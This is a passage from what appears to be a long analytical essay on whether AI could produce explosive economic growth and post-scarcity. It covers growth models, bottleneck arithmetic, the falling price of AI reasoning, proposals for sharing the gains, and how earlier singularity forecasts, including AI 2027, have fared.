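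The missed date is therefore a good argument against reading a calendar year off a fitted curve, but a poor one against accelerating growth from AI. The population loop failed because higher incomes stopped leading to more children, not because land or ideas ran out, and growth in the number of AI workers would not depend on that step.

### Workers that money can buy

Investment cannot produce more adult workers by next year, but it can produce more chips. If AI could do most human work, economic output would fund chips to run more AI workers, who would in turn produce more output. Erdil and Besiroglu call labour that investment can increase in this way "accumulable".

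Ideas make this loop stronger. Doubling the number of machines and workers should roughly double output. If some of them do research, technology improves as well, so output more than doubles. Each round of reinvestment therefore raises output by a larger percentage than the last. Erdil and Besiroglu find that, given published estimates of how fast ideas get harder to find, growth would accelerate even if doubling the machines and workers raised output by only about 60%.

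Growth could be explosive without any new ideas if AI workers were cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that a human brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that in 2023 the hardware and energy to match it cost about $15,000. If $15,000 bought the equivalent of an average American worker, an economy that invested 20% of its output could grow by more than 30% a year.

That calculation assumes the hardest part, which is software that can produce a full worker's output with the computing power of a human brain. It also leaves out the effect of surging demand on chip prices and the cost of robot bodies, when an industrial robot can cost around $100,000. Chips also wear out or become obsolete. If AI workers and other capital lost 30% of their value a year, the economy would have to invest about 40% of its output. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by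 explosive growth this century at about even.

### Two models of explosive growth

The research organisation Epoch AI built a fuller model called GATE, in which investors choose how much to spend on chips and AI development, and AI can do a larger share of tasks as it improves. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that world economic growth can pass 20% a year once AI has automated about 30% of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires automating roughly 50–70% of them.

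With its default settings, GATE projects that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho called this extremely unlikely when they published it, and looked for changes that would slow growth in the model. They let AI developers capture only part of the value they create, made investors unsure how much AI could automate, and assumed that workers who lose their tasks never move to other tasks. With all three changes, the simulated economy still grew by 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks.

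In GATE, the optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output and far more than the $500 billion announced for OpenAI's Stargate project. The potential gain in the model is most of the world's annual wage bill of about $50 trillion, so almost any expense to reach it sooner is worthwhile. Investors may be spending too little, or the model may leave out obstacles that they can see. Potlogea and Ho could not find the main cause of the gap. GATE has no explicit delays in adopting AI or building robots, which makes it too fast, but it also leaves out a software intelligence explosion and general technological progress, which could make it too slow.

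Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study how progress in one field speeds up research in others. Better software helps to design chips, better chips run more AI researchers, and both raise output, some of which pays for more research. The rising difficulty of finding new ideas works against this feedback. They use an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that American research productivity halves every 13 years. The same finding is a main piece of sceptical evidence in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*.

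In a model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, whether growth explodes depends on labour's share of income, how quickly research gets harder in each field, and how many tasks AI has taken over. If AI takes over the same share of tasks in every sector, 13% is enough to make growth explode. This threshold is surprisingly low, partly because machines and ideas already feed back into output and the economy starts fairly close to it. Which tasks AI takes over also matters. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers, reports that automating a task in chip research counts about ten times as much as automating one in the production of final goods.

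Davidson and colleagues' most striking simulation combines full automation of software research with 5% automation everywhere else, and it reaches a singularity within six years. The six years start once that much automation is in place, so the result is not a forecast for 2032. It also relies on a strong assumption about how tasks combine, called Cobb–Douglas, under which enough automated work can always make up for a shortage of human work. They describe the result as an illustration that leaves out bottlenecks.

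### How much a bottleneck costs

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. At an elasticity of 1, output can grow without limit if just one kind of work does. Below 1, every kind of work is essential, and whatever remains scarce limits total output.

Suppose that output needs two equally weighted kinds of task, say thinking and physical work, and that the elasticity is 0.5. Output is then

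Y = 2 · X₁ · X₂ / (X₁ + X₂)

where X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of the two kinds. Both start at 1, and AI makes only the thinking more plentiful.

| Amount of thinking (X₁) | Amount of physical work (X₂) | Total output | Share of income paid for thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 1% |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2.00 | 0% |

Unlimited thinking only doubles total output, and a tenfold increase in thinking is enough to produce most of that gain. Meanwhile, the share of income paid for thinking falls towards zero because people pay little for something so abundant.

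The doubling assumes that the people who used to do the thinking contribute nothing afterwards. If they all moved to physical work and doubled its supply, output would be four times its original level. So even a fixed bottleneck limits output less if displaced workers can help relieve it.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give the general rule. If tasks that make up a share s of all costs become unlimited, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

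(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so at an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited software would raise output by only about 2%. Unlimited supplies of all the thinking that people do for pay, about a third of the economy, would raise output by 50%. At an elasticity of 0.3, which Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain falls to about 18%.

At GATE's default elasticity of about 0.6, the same formula gives a gain of about 87%. If that one-time gain arrived over three years, the economy would grow by about 23% a year and then slow again. Erdil and Besiroglu make the related point that bottlenecks can cap the total gain from automation and still allow very fast growth while the automation is happening. A few years of 20% growth would therefore be extraordinary but would not prove that growth had become self-sustaining.

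### Weak links and the speed of automation

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in 2019. In their model, AI gradually takes over tasks in production and research. The tasks people still do may hold growth down, but growth can explode if AI takes over all of them. The economists take the pace of automation as given, so their model cannot explain what would make it rise.

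Jones and Tonetti tried to fill this gap with American data. They asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in several industries and judge when machines had taken them over, a method they call heroic. By this count, machines did 33% of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Growth stayed roughly steady throughout, so AI developers should be cautious about assuming that automating another 13% of tasks could set off an explosion.

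Income shares also suggest an elasticity well below 1. At an elasticity of 1, with equally weighted tasks, machines' share of income would have risen in line with their share of tasks, but it rose only from 35% to 42%. At a lower elasticity, machines earn less for each task they already do as they get cheaper at it, which holds down their share of income. This evidence is only as good as the task counts, but it is a reason to include bottlenecks in growth models.

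Jones and Tonetti then let automation speed up research and research speed up automation. They ran the model with two rates of improvement for machines:

- If machines keep improving as they have across private business, annual growth rises from about 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been on the old trend.
- If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth is 4.2% from the start of the simulation in 2020, above 6% by 2030 and close to 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks.

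These numbers are preliminary and have already changed. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) discusses a version in which the fastest scenario reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, on the view that automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume.

Even in the explosive scenario, output takes about 40 years to become infinite in the full model. A single equation with the same starting growth and feedback strength would get there in about 23 years. The full model takes longer because output is limited by the tasks that only people can do, such as deciding which matrix a computer should invert. Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will not accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of these weak links.

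Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks matter, but argue that new automation can remove bottlenecks faster than the existing ones slow growth. Jones and Tonetti's equations show how fast that would have to be. When the split of income between machines and workers is steady and the elasticity is 0.3, income per person grows about 1.4 times as fast as the share of human-only tasks shrinks, plus a little for people getting better at their work. In the slower scenario, that share starts by shrinking 1.7% a year, a rate that would halve it in about 40 years. If it halved every four years instead, income per person would grow by almost 30% a year, even with strong bottlenecks.

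The two camps disagree more about the speed of automation than about the mathematics. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. Someone who expects robots and AI to learn nearly every remaining job within 15 years can accept Jones and Tonetti's elasticity and still expect explosive growth. But anyone who thinks people will go on rewiring old buildings, running kindergartens and comforting dementia patients at night should expect growth to slow again, however good AI becomes at everything else.

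Jones and Tonetti ran a version of their model in which people keep 3% of tasks forever. In the slower scenario, growth in this version is indistinguishable from growth under complete automation for about 75 years. Growth data from that period therefore might not reveal whether an economy is heading for an explosion or a permanent bottleneck.

### Whether people will spend more on computation

Quiggin approaches bottlenecks through demand. Computation keeps getting cheaper, so people buy more of it, but total spending rises only if the amount they buy grows faster than the price falls. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, which is related to but different from the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

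Suppose the price of computation falls by 90%. At a demand elasticity of 1, people buy ten times as much and spend the same. At 0.5, they buy about three times as much and spend about a third as much. At 1.5, they buy about 32 times as much and their spending roughly triples. According to Quiggin, the elasticity has been so close to 1 for decades that information technology's share of the economy has stayed broadly constant despite enormous falls in price.

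When an industry is a small share of the economy, even very rapid progress in it has a limited effect on overall growth. If an industry makes up 2% of the economy and its output rises by 50% in a year, it adds about one percentage point to total growth. For computation to dominate the economy, spending on it has to keep rising as its price falls. Otherwise, Quiggin expects companies to lose most of the money they are investing in AI and the data centre boom to end.

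The past is an uncertain guide here because most computers have helped people work instead of replacing them. An AI system that can do a whole job could be paid for with money that now goes to wages, which is far more than is spent on software. Demand could then become much more sensitive to price, perhaps suddenly, when AI becomes cheaper than a worker for many jobs at once. But spending on each newly automated task would still fall as the task became more abundant, following the pattern in the table above. Computation's share would keep growing only while AI kept moving into new tasks.

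### What would change first

The models disagree about how fast output would grow, and also about what would change before it did.

| Model | Elasticity between tasks | Likely early change | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATE, from Potlogea and Ho | About 0.6 | Investment in AI rises to trillions of dollars a year | Above 20% a year at about 30% automation |
| Davidson and colleagues | 1 in the basic model | AI software and chips improve faster | Doubles at about 8% automation in every sector |
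| Jones and Tonetti | 0.3 | Human-only tasks disappear faster | Slow at first, even if an explosion follows |

In GATE, investors spend heavily before most of the gains arrive. High investment on its own is weak evidence of an explosion, because ordinary rapid progress also depends on companies buying more chips, and investors can be wrong. The evidence would be stronger if revenue from AI systems' work paid for the next, larger round of chips. Davidson and colleagues describe a similar threshold, where a dollar the economy spends on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output.

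In the model of Davidson and colleagues, research should speed up before the wider economy does, and automation of chip research is especially worth watching because it has a large effect. Economic growth is a late sign, because by the time it has doubled, the economy is already most of the way to the threshold for explosive growth. Crossing that threshold may not be visible, since an economy just above it could take many decades to explode.

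For Jones and Tonetti, the most useful measure to track would be the share of research and production tasks that still need people. Listing the many things AI does brilliantly reveals little about the few it cannot do. If the human-only share began to halve every few years, their model would predict much faster growth, even before it appeared in output statistics.

Quiggin's argument is a reason to watch how much customers spend on computation as its price falls. Expectations alone can drive enough spending on new data centres to raise computation's share of the economy for a few years. Revenue from AI users is harder to sustain without real demand. If that revenue stopped growing while the price of computation kept falling, the boom would look more like earlier ones in information technology.

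## What post-scarcity would require

Total output could grow very fast and still leave most people paying rent and going to work. Post-scarcity bundles together four changes:

- Thinking becomes cheap because AI does it.
- Physical goods become cheap.
- People can live well without a job.
- Nearly everyone shares in the gains.

Each part of post-scarcity can arrive without the others. AI could answer legal and medical questions for a fraction of a cent while rent and food cost the same as before. An oil-rich state can support citizens who do not work, though they still buy goods at ordinary prices. The Nordic countries share health care and schooling broadly, although neither is cheap to provide. Robots could make goods at almost no cost while their owners kept most of the gains. Forecasters who promise abundance often have different parts in mind.

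### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

The economist John Maynard Keynes made the classic forecast in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), predicting that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high within a hundred years. That takes growth of only 1.4% to 2.1% a year. A century of ordinary progress, with no acceleration, would therefore be enough to reach his version of abundance if there were no major wars and little population growth.

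Keynes thought this could solve humanity's "economic problem" by meeting absolute needs, such as the need for food, which people feel whatever their neighbours have. Relative needs may have no limit, because people feel them only out of a wish to be above their neighbours. Once absolute needs were met, he expected people to turn to other things and share out the remaining work, perhaps in a fifteen-hour week. He expected "technological unemployment", in which machines displace workers faster than the economy finds new uses for them, to be temporary. He worried more about what people would do with their freedom, and dreaded something like a general "nervous breakdown".

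Since 1930, incomes in Britain and the United States have grown roughly as Keynes predicted, but full-time workers still do far more than fifteen hours a week. At five times the hourly pay, someone who worked 48 hours a week in 1930 could earn the same real income in about ten. People instead took much of the gain as more and better goods, and the gain was not evenly spread. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* argues that working hours stopped falling in the 1980s and that the well-off have taken most of the productivity gains since. Newer forecasts could also be right about growth but wrong about how much leisure it will bring.

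### What AI leaders promise

*Machines of Loving Grace*, by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, is the most detailed optimistic forecast from inside the industry. Amodei imagines millions of AI systems, each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and asks what they could do in five to ten years. He expects them to cure most diseases. He is less confident about poverty, since reducing it also depends on institutions, the level of corruption and people's willingness to change.

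His "dream scenario" for poor countries is growth of 20% a year, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. If the population did not grow, income in sub-Saharan Africa, which he puts at about $2,000 a head, would reach about $5,000 after five years, $12,000 after ten, and the current American level of $75,000 after about 20. Most Americans still need to work at that income, so even 20 years of such growth, which almost no country has ever sustained, would fall short of post-scarcity.

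The entrepreneur Elon Musk goes much further. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, quotes him as saying that work will be optional in less than 20 years, perhaps in 10 or 15, and that people will have no need to save money. At the White House in September 2026, Musk predicted an "age of abundance" with a universal high income and better medical care for everyone than he himself gets now. Stanciuc (2026), in *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*, reports that a journalist called back, "Not if they haven't got a job." Musk replied that jobs have always changed, which did not address the journalist's point about how people without a job would pay.

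OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, no longer thinks fixed cash payments alone would be enough, according to Knight. He favours giving citizens a stake in AI, through a public fund or a personal allowance of computing power.

### Bostrom's solved world

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) starts where these forecasts end. He supposes that AI development goes well and leads to a "post-instrumental" condition, in which human effort serves no practical purpose. He calls the loss of jobs to machines shallow redundancy. Under deep redundancy, even private efforts lose their point because, for example, tiny robots could exercise a person's muscles during sleep and AI could edit new skills directly into the brain.

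Bostrom is fairly optimistic about such a life. He thinks it could be full of beauty and pleasure, that AI could set people absorbing challenges, and that they could still love and appreciate what is good. Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, objects that Bostrom never works out how to weigh these pleasures against a loss of meaning. Amodei sees less of a problem because most people already enjoy things like swimming or video games without being the best in the world at anything.

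Bostrom's condition goes well beyond what most people mean by post-scarcity. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, earlier writers mostly imagined "shallow" utopias, where scarcity remains but the government distributes resources fairly. A society could achieve this with far less advanced technology than Bostrom's condition requires, and parts of it exist already.

### When part of the basket becomes free

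Suppose a household spends all its income on a fixed basket of goods and services, and 40% of that basket, by cost, becomes free. The rest costs 60% of the old total, so the same income buys about 1.67 times as much (1 / 0.6). At 2% growth a year, real incomes take about 26 years to rise that far. The gain would be large, but the household would still have to pay for the other 60%.

| Share of the basket that becomes free | Baskets the same income buys | Weekly hours needed to buy the old basket (40 before) |
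|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 32 |
| 40% | 1.67 | 24 |
| 62.5% | 2.67 | 15 |
| 90% | 10 | 4 |
| 99% | 100 | 0.4 |

Keynes's fifteen-hour week would require almost two-thirds of the basket to become free. Most of the gain comes at the far end of the table, when the last expensive items get cheap. Whether the cheap items are free or nearly free also makes little difference. If 40% of the basket became 90% cheaper instead of free, income would still buy 1.56 times as much.

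The table holds hourly pay and other prices constant, but both could change. People whose work AI now does for free may earn less. Everyone else has money left over to bid for whatever remains scarce. If that bidding raised the price of the other 60% of the basket by two-thirds, the basket would cost as much as before, and landlords and other owners of scarce things would collect the entire gain.

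### What stays scarce

Land is the clearest example, since AI cannot make more of it in central London. Taller buildings and faster transport can make existing land more useful, but planning laws often prevent both. Amodei says regulation or misplaced fear has also held back technologies that work, including nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts, and he thinks clinical trials take longer than they need to.

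Energy and materials limit how cheap physical goods can get. If they make up a fifth of the cost of a car and everything else becomes free, the car still costs a fifth as much as before. AI might also lower the cost of mining and power generation, but new mines and power plants take years to build.

People's time and attention cannot be copied the way software can. In the interview *What remains scarce after AGI*, the economists Imas and Trammell (2026) discuss the "relational sector", the services that customers value partly because a person provides them. For example, the time of a child's favourite teacher would remain limited even if a machine could teach equally well.

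Status goods are the hardest case, as Keynes saw, because only a tenth of people can be in the top tenth of anything. *New Book Summary*, a reader's account of Bostrom's book, says that status stays limited even in his solved world. Post-scarcity would therefore be impossible if it meant satisfying every wish. A workable definition has to cover housing, food, care, energy and similar goods, and leave out the wish to own more than other people.

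### The falling price of thinking

AI reasoning has become much cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI study that tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

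The price of a given level of AI ability falls fastest just after AI first reaches that level, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition and better technology drive the price down. Some of the measured fall may therefore come from shrinking profit margins. Prices could also be below cost because investors are willing to cover AI companies' losses.

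Prices have fallen much more slowly by another measure. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, studied capability-adjusted list prices across the whole market, not just the cheapest model that reaches each score. The adjusted price per token (a short piece of text that a model reads or writes) fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a plausible range of roughly 10% to 59%. It did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. Zhu found no firm evidence that the price per completed task fell, but those data cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier and cannot test Epoch's figure.

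Both results can be right. A buyer who only needs last year's performance can save a great deal by always switching to the cheapest model that provides it, while one who keeps paying for the best model gets more for the money but may not see a smaller bill. Finished work also costs more than the thinking in it, since someone may have to check the answer, fix mistakes and take responsibility for the result.

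Rougher evidence in the Epoch study suggests that prices have fallen at about the same exponential rate since late 2021, which ordinary rapid progress could produce. A sustained acceleration in the decline would be more informative, unless shrinking margins or faster-growing inputs explained it.

### Whether essentials are following

The prices of housing, care, food and energy have not fallen at a comparable rate. If rents fell 13-fold in a year, a monthly rent of $1,500 would drop to about $115, a change that would be obvious without statistical analysis.

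Roodman and Bye say AI's price is falling 18 times faster than that of lithium batteries and 54 times faster than that of electricity in the century up to 1973. If those multiples compare compound rates, batteries became about 13% cheaper each year and electricity about 5%. At 5% a year, electricity became roughly a hundred times cheaper over the century. Cheaper electricity transformed daily life, but people kept working and spent the savings on new things, many of which used electricity.

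Health care is even further from abundance. Americans spent $14,775 each on it in 2024, almost twice the average in comparable rich countries, according to figures cited by Stanciuc. They also live about 3.7 years less. Spending depends on how much care people use as well as its price, and diet, accidents and violence also affect lifespans. But such a large gap between countries with access to much the same medicine suggests that how a country organises and pays for care matters a great deal, so cheaper diagnosis by AI would not automatically reduce spending.

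### Wages when machines can replace people

Who benefits from cheap goods depends partly on what happens to wages. Economists usually treat machines and workers as complements overall. For example, a haulage company that buys more lorries needs more drivers, which pushes up drivers' pay. Self-driving lorries substitute for drivers, so buying more of them doesn't raise drivers' pay.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that AI could make this the normal case. While machines still need workers, adding machines makes labour scarcer and more valuable, which limits how much richer the owners of capital can become than everyone else. That limit disappears once machines can do all the work. If capital then earned 20% a year, a family that reinvested 80% of its returns would multiply its wealth about 86-fold in 30 years, while one that reinvested 40% would multiply it about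 tenfold. A family with no capital would also have no wages to invest, so it could not start building wealth this way.

*Dos Capital*, a critique, lists several strong assumptions that the argument depends on but leaves unstated, including that humans remain the main owners of capital, that they can invest sensibly in a world of far more capable minds, and that everyone respects property rights indefinitely. If these fail, inequality among people might not be the biggest problem.

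Amodei expects people to keep earning for some time. If AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% becomes more valuable, and people can specialise in it. Even if AI could do everything better, its owners would use their limited chips and robots where they earn the most and leave other work to people. But this protects people's pay only while chips and robots are scarce. If an AI system can do an hour of bookkeeping for $5, employers have little reason to pay a person more than that, and if the cost fell 13-fold, the limit would drop to 38 cents. Amodei accepts that in the long run AI will probably become so cheap and capable that the current economic system no longer makes sense.

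### Sharing the gains

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare the main proposals by how much control they give people over the machines that produce the income. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI and robots that can do essentially all human work.)

| Proposal | What people receive | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Regular cash payments | People depend on a state that no longer needs their work |
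| Universal basic services | Free essentials such as housing, food and care | The state chooses what people get |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from assets that the state owns | Whoever runs the state controls the assets |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares in companies | People may sell too early or invest badly, unless rules prevent it |

If computing keeps getting cheaper while land does not, Altman's proposed allowance of computing power will buy less and less housing. Shares in companies that own a wide range of assets would be a safer stake.

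The deepest disagreement is over whether people without economic power could rely on payments at all. Historically, workers could strike, and governments needed them healthy and educated. Trammell and Ho describe the worry that democracy and welfare may fade once workers lose that leverage and governments no longer need them. They consider giving citizens physical "kill switches" over some machines to replace the threat of a strike, though they recognise the immense risks. They also point out that nearly every developed country already supports large groups who do little paid work, especially the elderly. This precedent is encouraging but limited, because pensioners vote in countries whose governments still depend on taxing workers.

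Very fast growth would make redistribution easier to afford. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* raises the possibility that even a tiny amount of it would let the poor live like kings. If output per person rose 100-fold, 1% of it would give everyone today's average income. A rise that large would take about 18 years at 30% annual growth, but more than 150 years at 3%. So under ordinary rapid progress, a comfortable universal income would need a large share of the economy for generations. The same essay warns that cheap AI labour removes a reason for governments to serve their citizens, so redistribution might shrink even as it became more affordable.

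Post-scarcity would also require a source of funding. In a 2026 essay that Knight quotes, Amodei suggests taxing the relevant companies or raising the tax on capital gains. According to Claw Times, OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper proposes shifting taxes from labour to capital, since falling wages would shrink the payroll taxes that fund much of the American welfare state. In *Token Taxes*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) prefer a surcharge on AI use at the point of sale, though a company that runs its own models for its own work makes no sale to tax.

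A tax can also be too high. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) compare taxing self-sustaining AI systems to harvesting, where taking more now leaves less to grow. The best rate therefore depends on how much people value income today over income later.

National schemes would leave out most of the world if a few countries owned nearly all the AI. Bostrom (2025) proposes that AGI companies sell shares widely across borders. However, the poorest people have no savings to buy shares with.

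### Signs of abundance and signs of a boom

Investment in data centres, computing hardware and networks reached 1.4% of American output in early 2026, up from 0.7%, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. This spending shows that one sector is booming. It could even make essentials more expensive for a while, because data centres compete with households for electricity and with housebuilders for land and workers.

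A better measure is how many hours a typical person must work to pay for a home, food, care and energy. It depends on both prices and wages, so a recession that cut both would not look like abundance.

| Measure | Boom in one sector | Movement towards post-scarcity |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of typical pay needed for essentials | Steady or rising, with a few items falling | Falling for housing, food, care and energy together |
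| Working hours | Falling mainly for people who lose jobs and income | Falling widely, with no loss of purchasing power |
| Income apart from wages | Growing mainly for shareholders | Enough for most people to pay for essentials |
| Access for poorer people and countries | Limited to cheap digital services | Includes physical goods and care |

Shorter working hours don't necessarily indicate post-scarcity, because subsidies can also produce them. OpenAI's policy paper proposes subsidising a four-day week. Cutting a 40-hour week to 32 hours with no loss of weekly pay raises hourly pay by 25%. Unless output per hour has risen as much, someone other than the workers pays for the extra leisure.

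Keynes expected abundance to come gradually, as "problems of economic necessity" disappeared for larger and larger groups of people. A survey could track this by counting how many people could stop working for several years without losing their home or medical care. Today, most people who could do so are rich or retired.

The speed at which abundance arrived would be better evidence that AI progress had accelerated itself than abundance alone, which a century or two of ordinary growth might also produce. If real hourly pay rises 2% a year, the hours of work needed to buy a fixed basket of essentials take 35 years to halve. If they halved within five years across many countries, without a large increase in subsidies, ordinary progress would be an unlikely explanation.

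## Signs that forecasters named in advance

Signs that a forecaster wrote down beforehand are a harder test of a forecast than events picked out afterward because they fit, since specific signs can fail to appear. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, the forecaster Eli Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to come true, but detailed ones give people definite hypotheses to check, even when each detail is unlikely.

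### Vinge's symptoms

In his 1993 essay, Vinge listed symptoms he expected as the singularity approached. Automation would take over increasingly high-level jobs, leaving truly productive work to a shrinking elite. Radical ideas would become commonplace faster. This had seemed to take decades when he began writing, and by 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months, though he admitted he might just be losing his imagination with age. Other creative people would also run into the "opaque wall" that science-fiction writers met when they tried to picture the future.

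Vinge's first symptom has appeared. His examples were programs for algebra and technical drawing, whereas AI now writes much of the code that skilled programmers used to write. But machines were taking over increasingly skilled work long before AI, so ordinary rapid progress would produce this symptom too. Nobody can tell whether the other two have appeared, because Vinge gave no way to measure them.

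Unusually, Vinge also named a sign that the singularity would not happen. If matching the brain took far more computing power than most experts thought, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of chip design. Performance did not level off, so his forecast passed this test. The clock speeds of ordinary processors stalled in the mid-2000s, but chipmakers kept raising total performance by running many processors side by side. The computing power used in the largest AI training runs has also kept growing fast, although part of that growth comes from spending more money on chips.

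Vinge also expected the event that set off the singularity to surprise people, perhaps even the researchers involved. That makes his forecast harder to test, because both a long list of symptoms and a lack of warning would fit it. His dates are firmer, with a window that closes at the end of 2030, four years from now.

### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. He repeated both dates, which have not yet passed, in his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

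"Human-level" is hard to score when AI is far better than most people at some tasks and worse at others. Kurzweil made his forecast of human-level AI checkable in 2002 by betting the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. To pass, the computer must convince judges in typed conversation that it is human. The rules require two-hour interviews, a much harder test than the five-minute chats in which language models have already passed as human. A pass would show that AI can converse well, but it would be little evidence that AI was speeding up its own progress.

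Kurzweil predicted that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. That comparison has no agreed unit. If the unit is computing operations per second, enough chips could meet the target even if AI contributed nothing to AI research.

In 2010, Kurzweil judged 86% of his own predictions for 2009 to be correct. But in 2020, volunteers organised by the researcher Stuart Armstrong judged more than half of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 to be false.

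### "AI 2027" and its grading

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) made far more specific predictions in *AI 2027*. Their scenario follows a fictional leading company from 2025 through 2027, with AI taking over all coding early in 2027 and superintelligence arriving by the end of that year. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later because they also gave weight to much slower paths.

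In February 2026, AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as predicted (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026).

| Prediction for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming tasks, by mid-2025 | Best score 74.5% |
| $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
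| A $500 billion valuation by June | OpenAI reached it by October |
| Leading company 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | 0–2 months ahead |
| AI agents that are impressive but unreliable | Broadly correct |

The 65% depends on how the graders combined the predictions. They averaged by category because seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. A plain average of the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70–90%.

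In the scenario, rapid acceleration begins at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin after about 32 months, in late 2027. The AI Futures Project also expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future, so it moved the start to mid-2028.

Almost every prediction in the table would also come true under ordinary rapid progress. The scenario's acceleration comes mainly in 2027, so an accurate forecast of 2025 shows that the forecasters understood the trends but is little evidence that progress will later break from them.

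They also named three milestones for the end of 2026: annualised revenue of $55 billion for the leading company, a valuation of $2.5 trillion, and software research running 1.9 times as fast as it would without AI. The first two are close to being met. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November, according to the Associated Press, and its later share price implies about $2.2 trillion. A boom in ordinary AI products could produce both the revenue and the valuation.

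The third milestone is more informative, and Anthropic may have reached it early. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from METR's November estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They conclude that AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the scenario. If software normally supplies half of all progress and computing power grows as before, software progress must be about 2.4 times as fast, well above 1.9. But METR would not be surprised by an overall speed-up as low as 1.3, for which the same arithmetic gives only about 1.5 for software.

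### Forecasts that keep moving

The scenario's dates have changed several times. Full coding automation here means that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is a later milestone, reached when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
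|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Full coding automation | 2029 | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Full coding automation | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Full coding automation | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The April figures are from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A median doesn't show how uncertain a forecast is. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that full coding automation would come before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

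METR's estimate was the biggest single reason for the November change. Lifland and colleagues say that even their most aggressive model in August gave less than a 4% chance to a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI by November. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's number is too high. Suppose someone fully trusted the 4%, and thought METR would report such a number 80% of the time if the speed-up were real and 15% of the time if it were not. After reading METR's report, that person should put the chance that the speed-up is real at only about 18%. Lifland and colleagues had many other reasons to doubt their model, and they mostly looked for the error there rather than in METR's number. Still, because one estimate moved their forecast this far, the next could move it back.

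### Clark's odds on research without people

In May 2026, Clark estimated in *Automating AI Research* that there was at least a 60% chance of AI research and development happening with no human involvement by the end of 2028. He described the milestone as an AI system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". He did not expect this in 2026, but thought a small model, well short of the most advanced, might train its own successor within a year or two.

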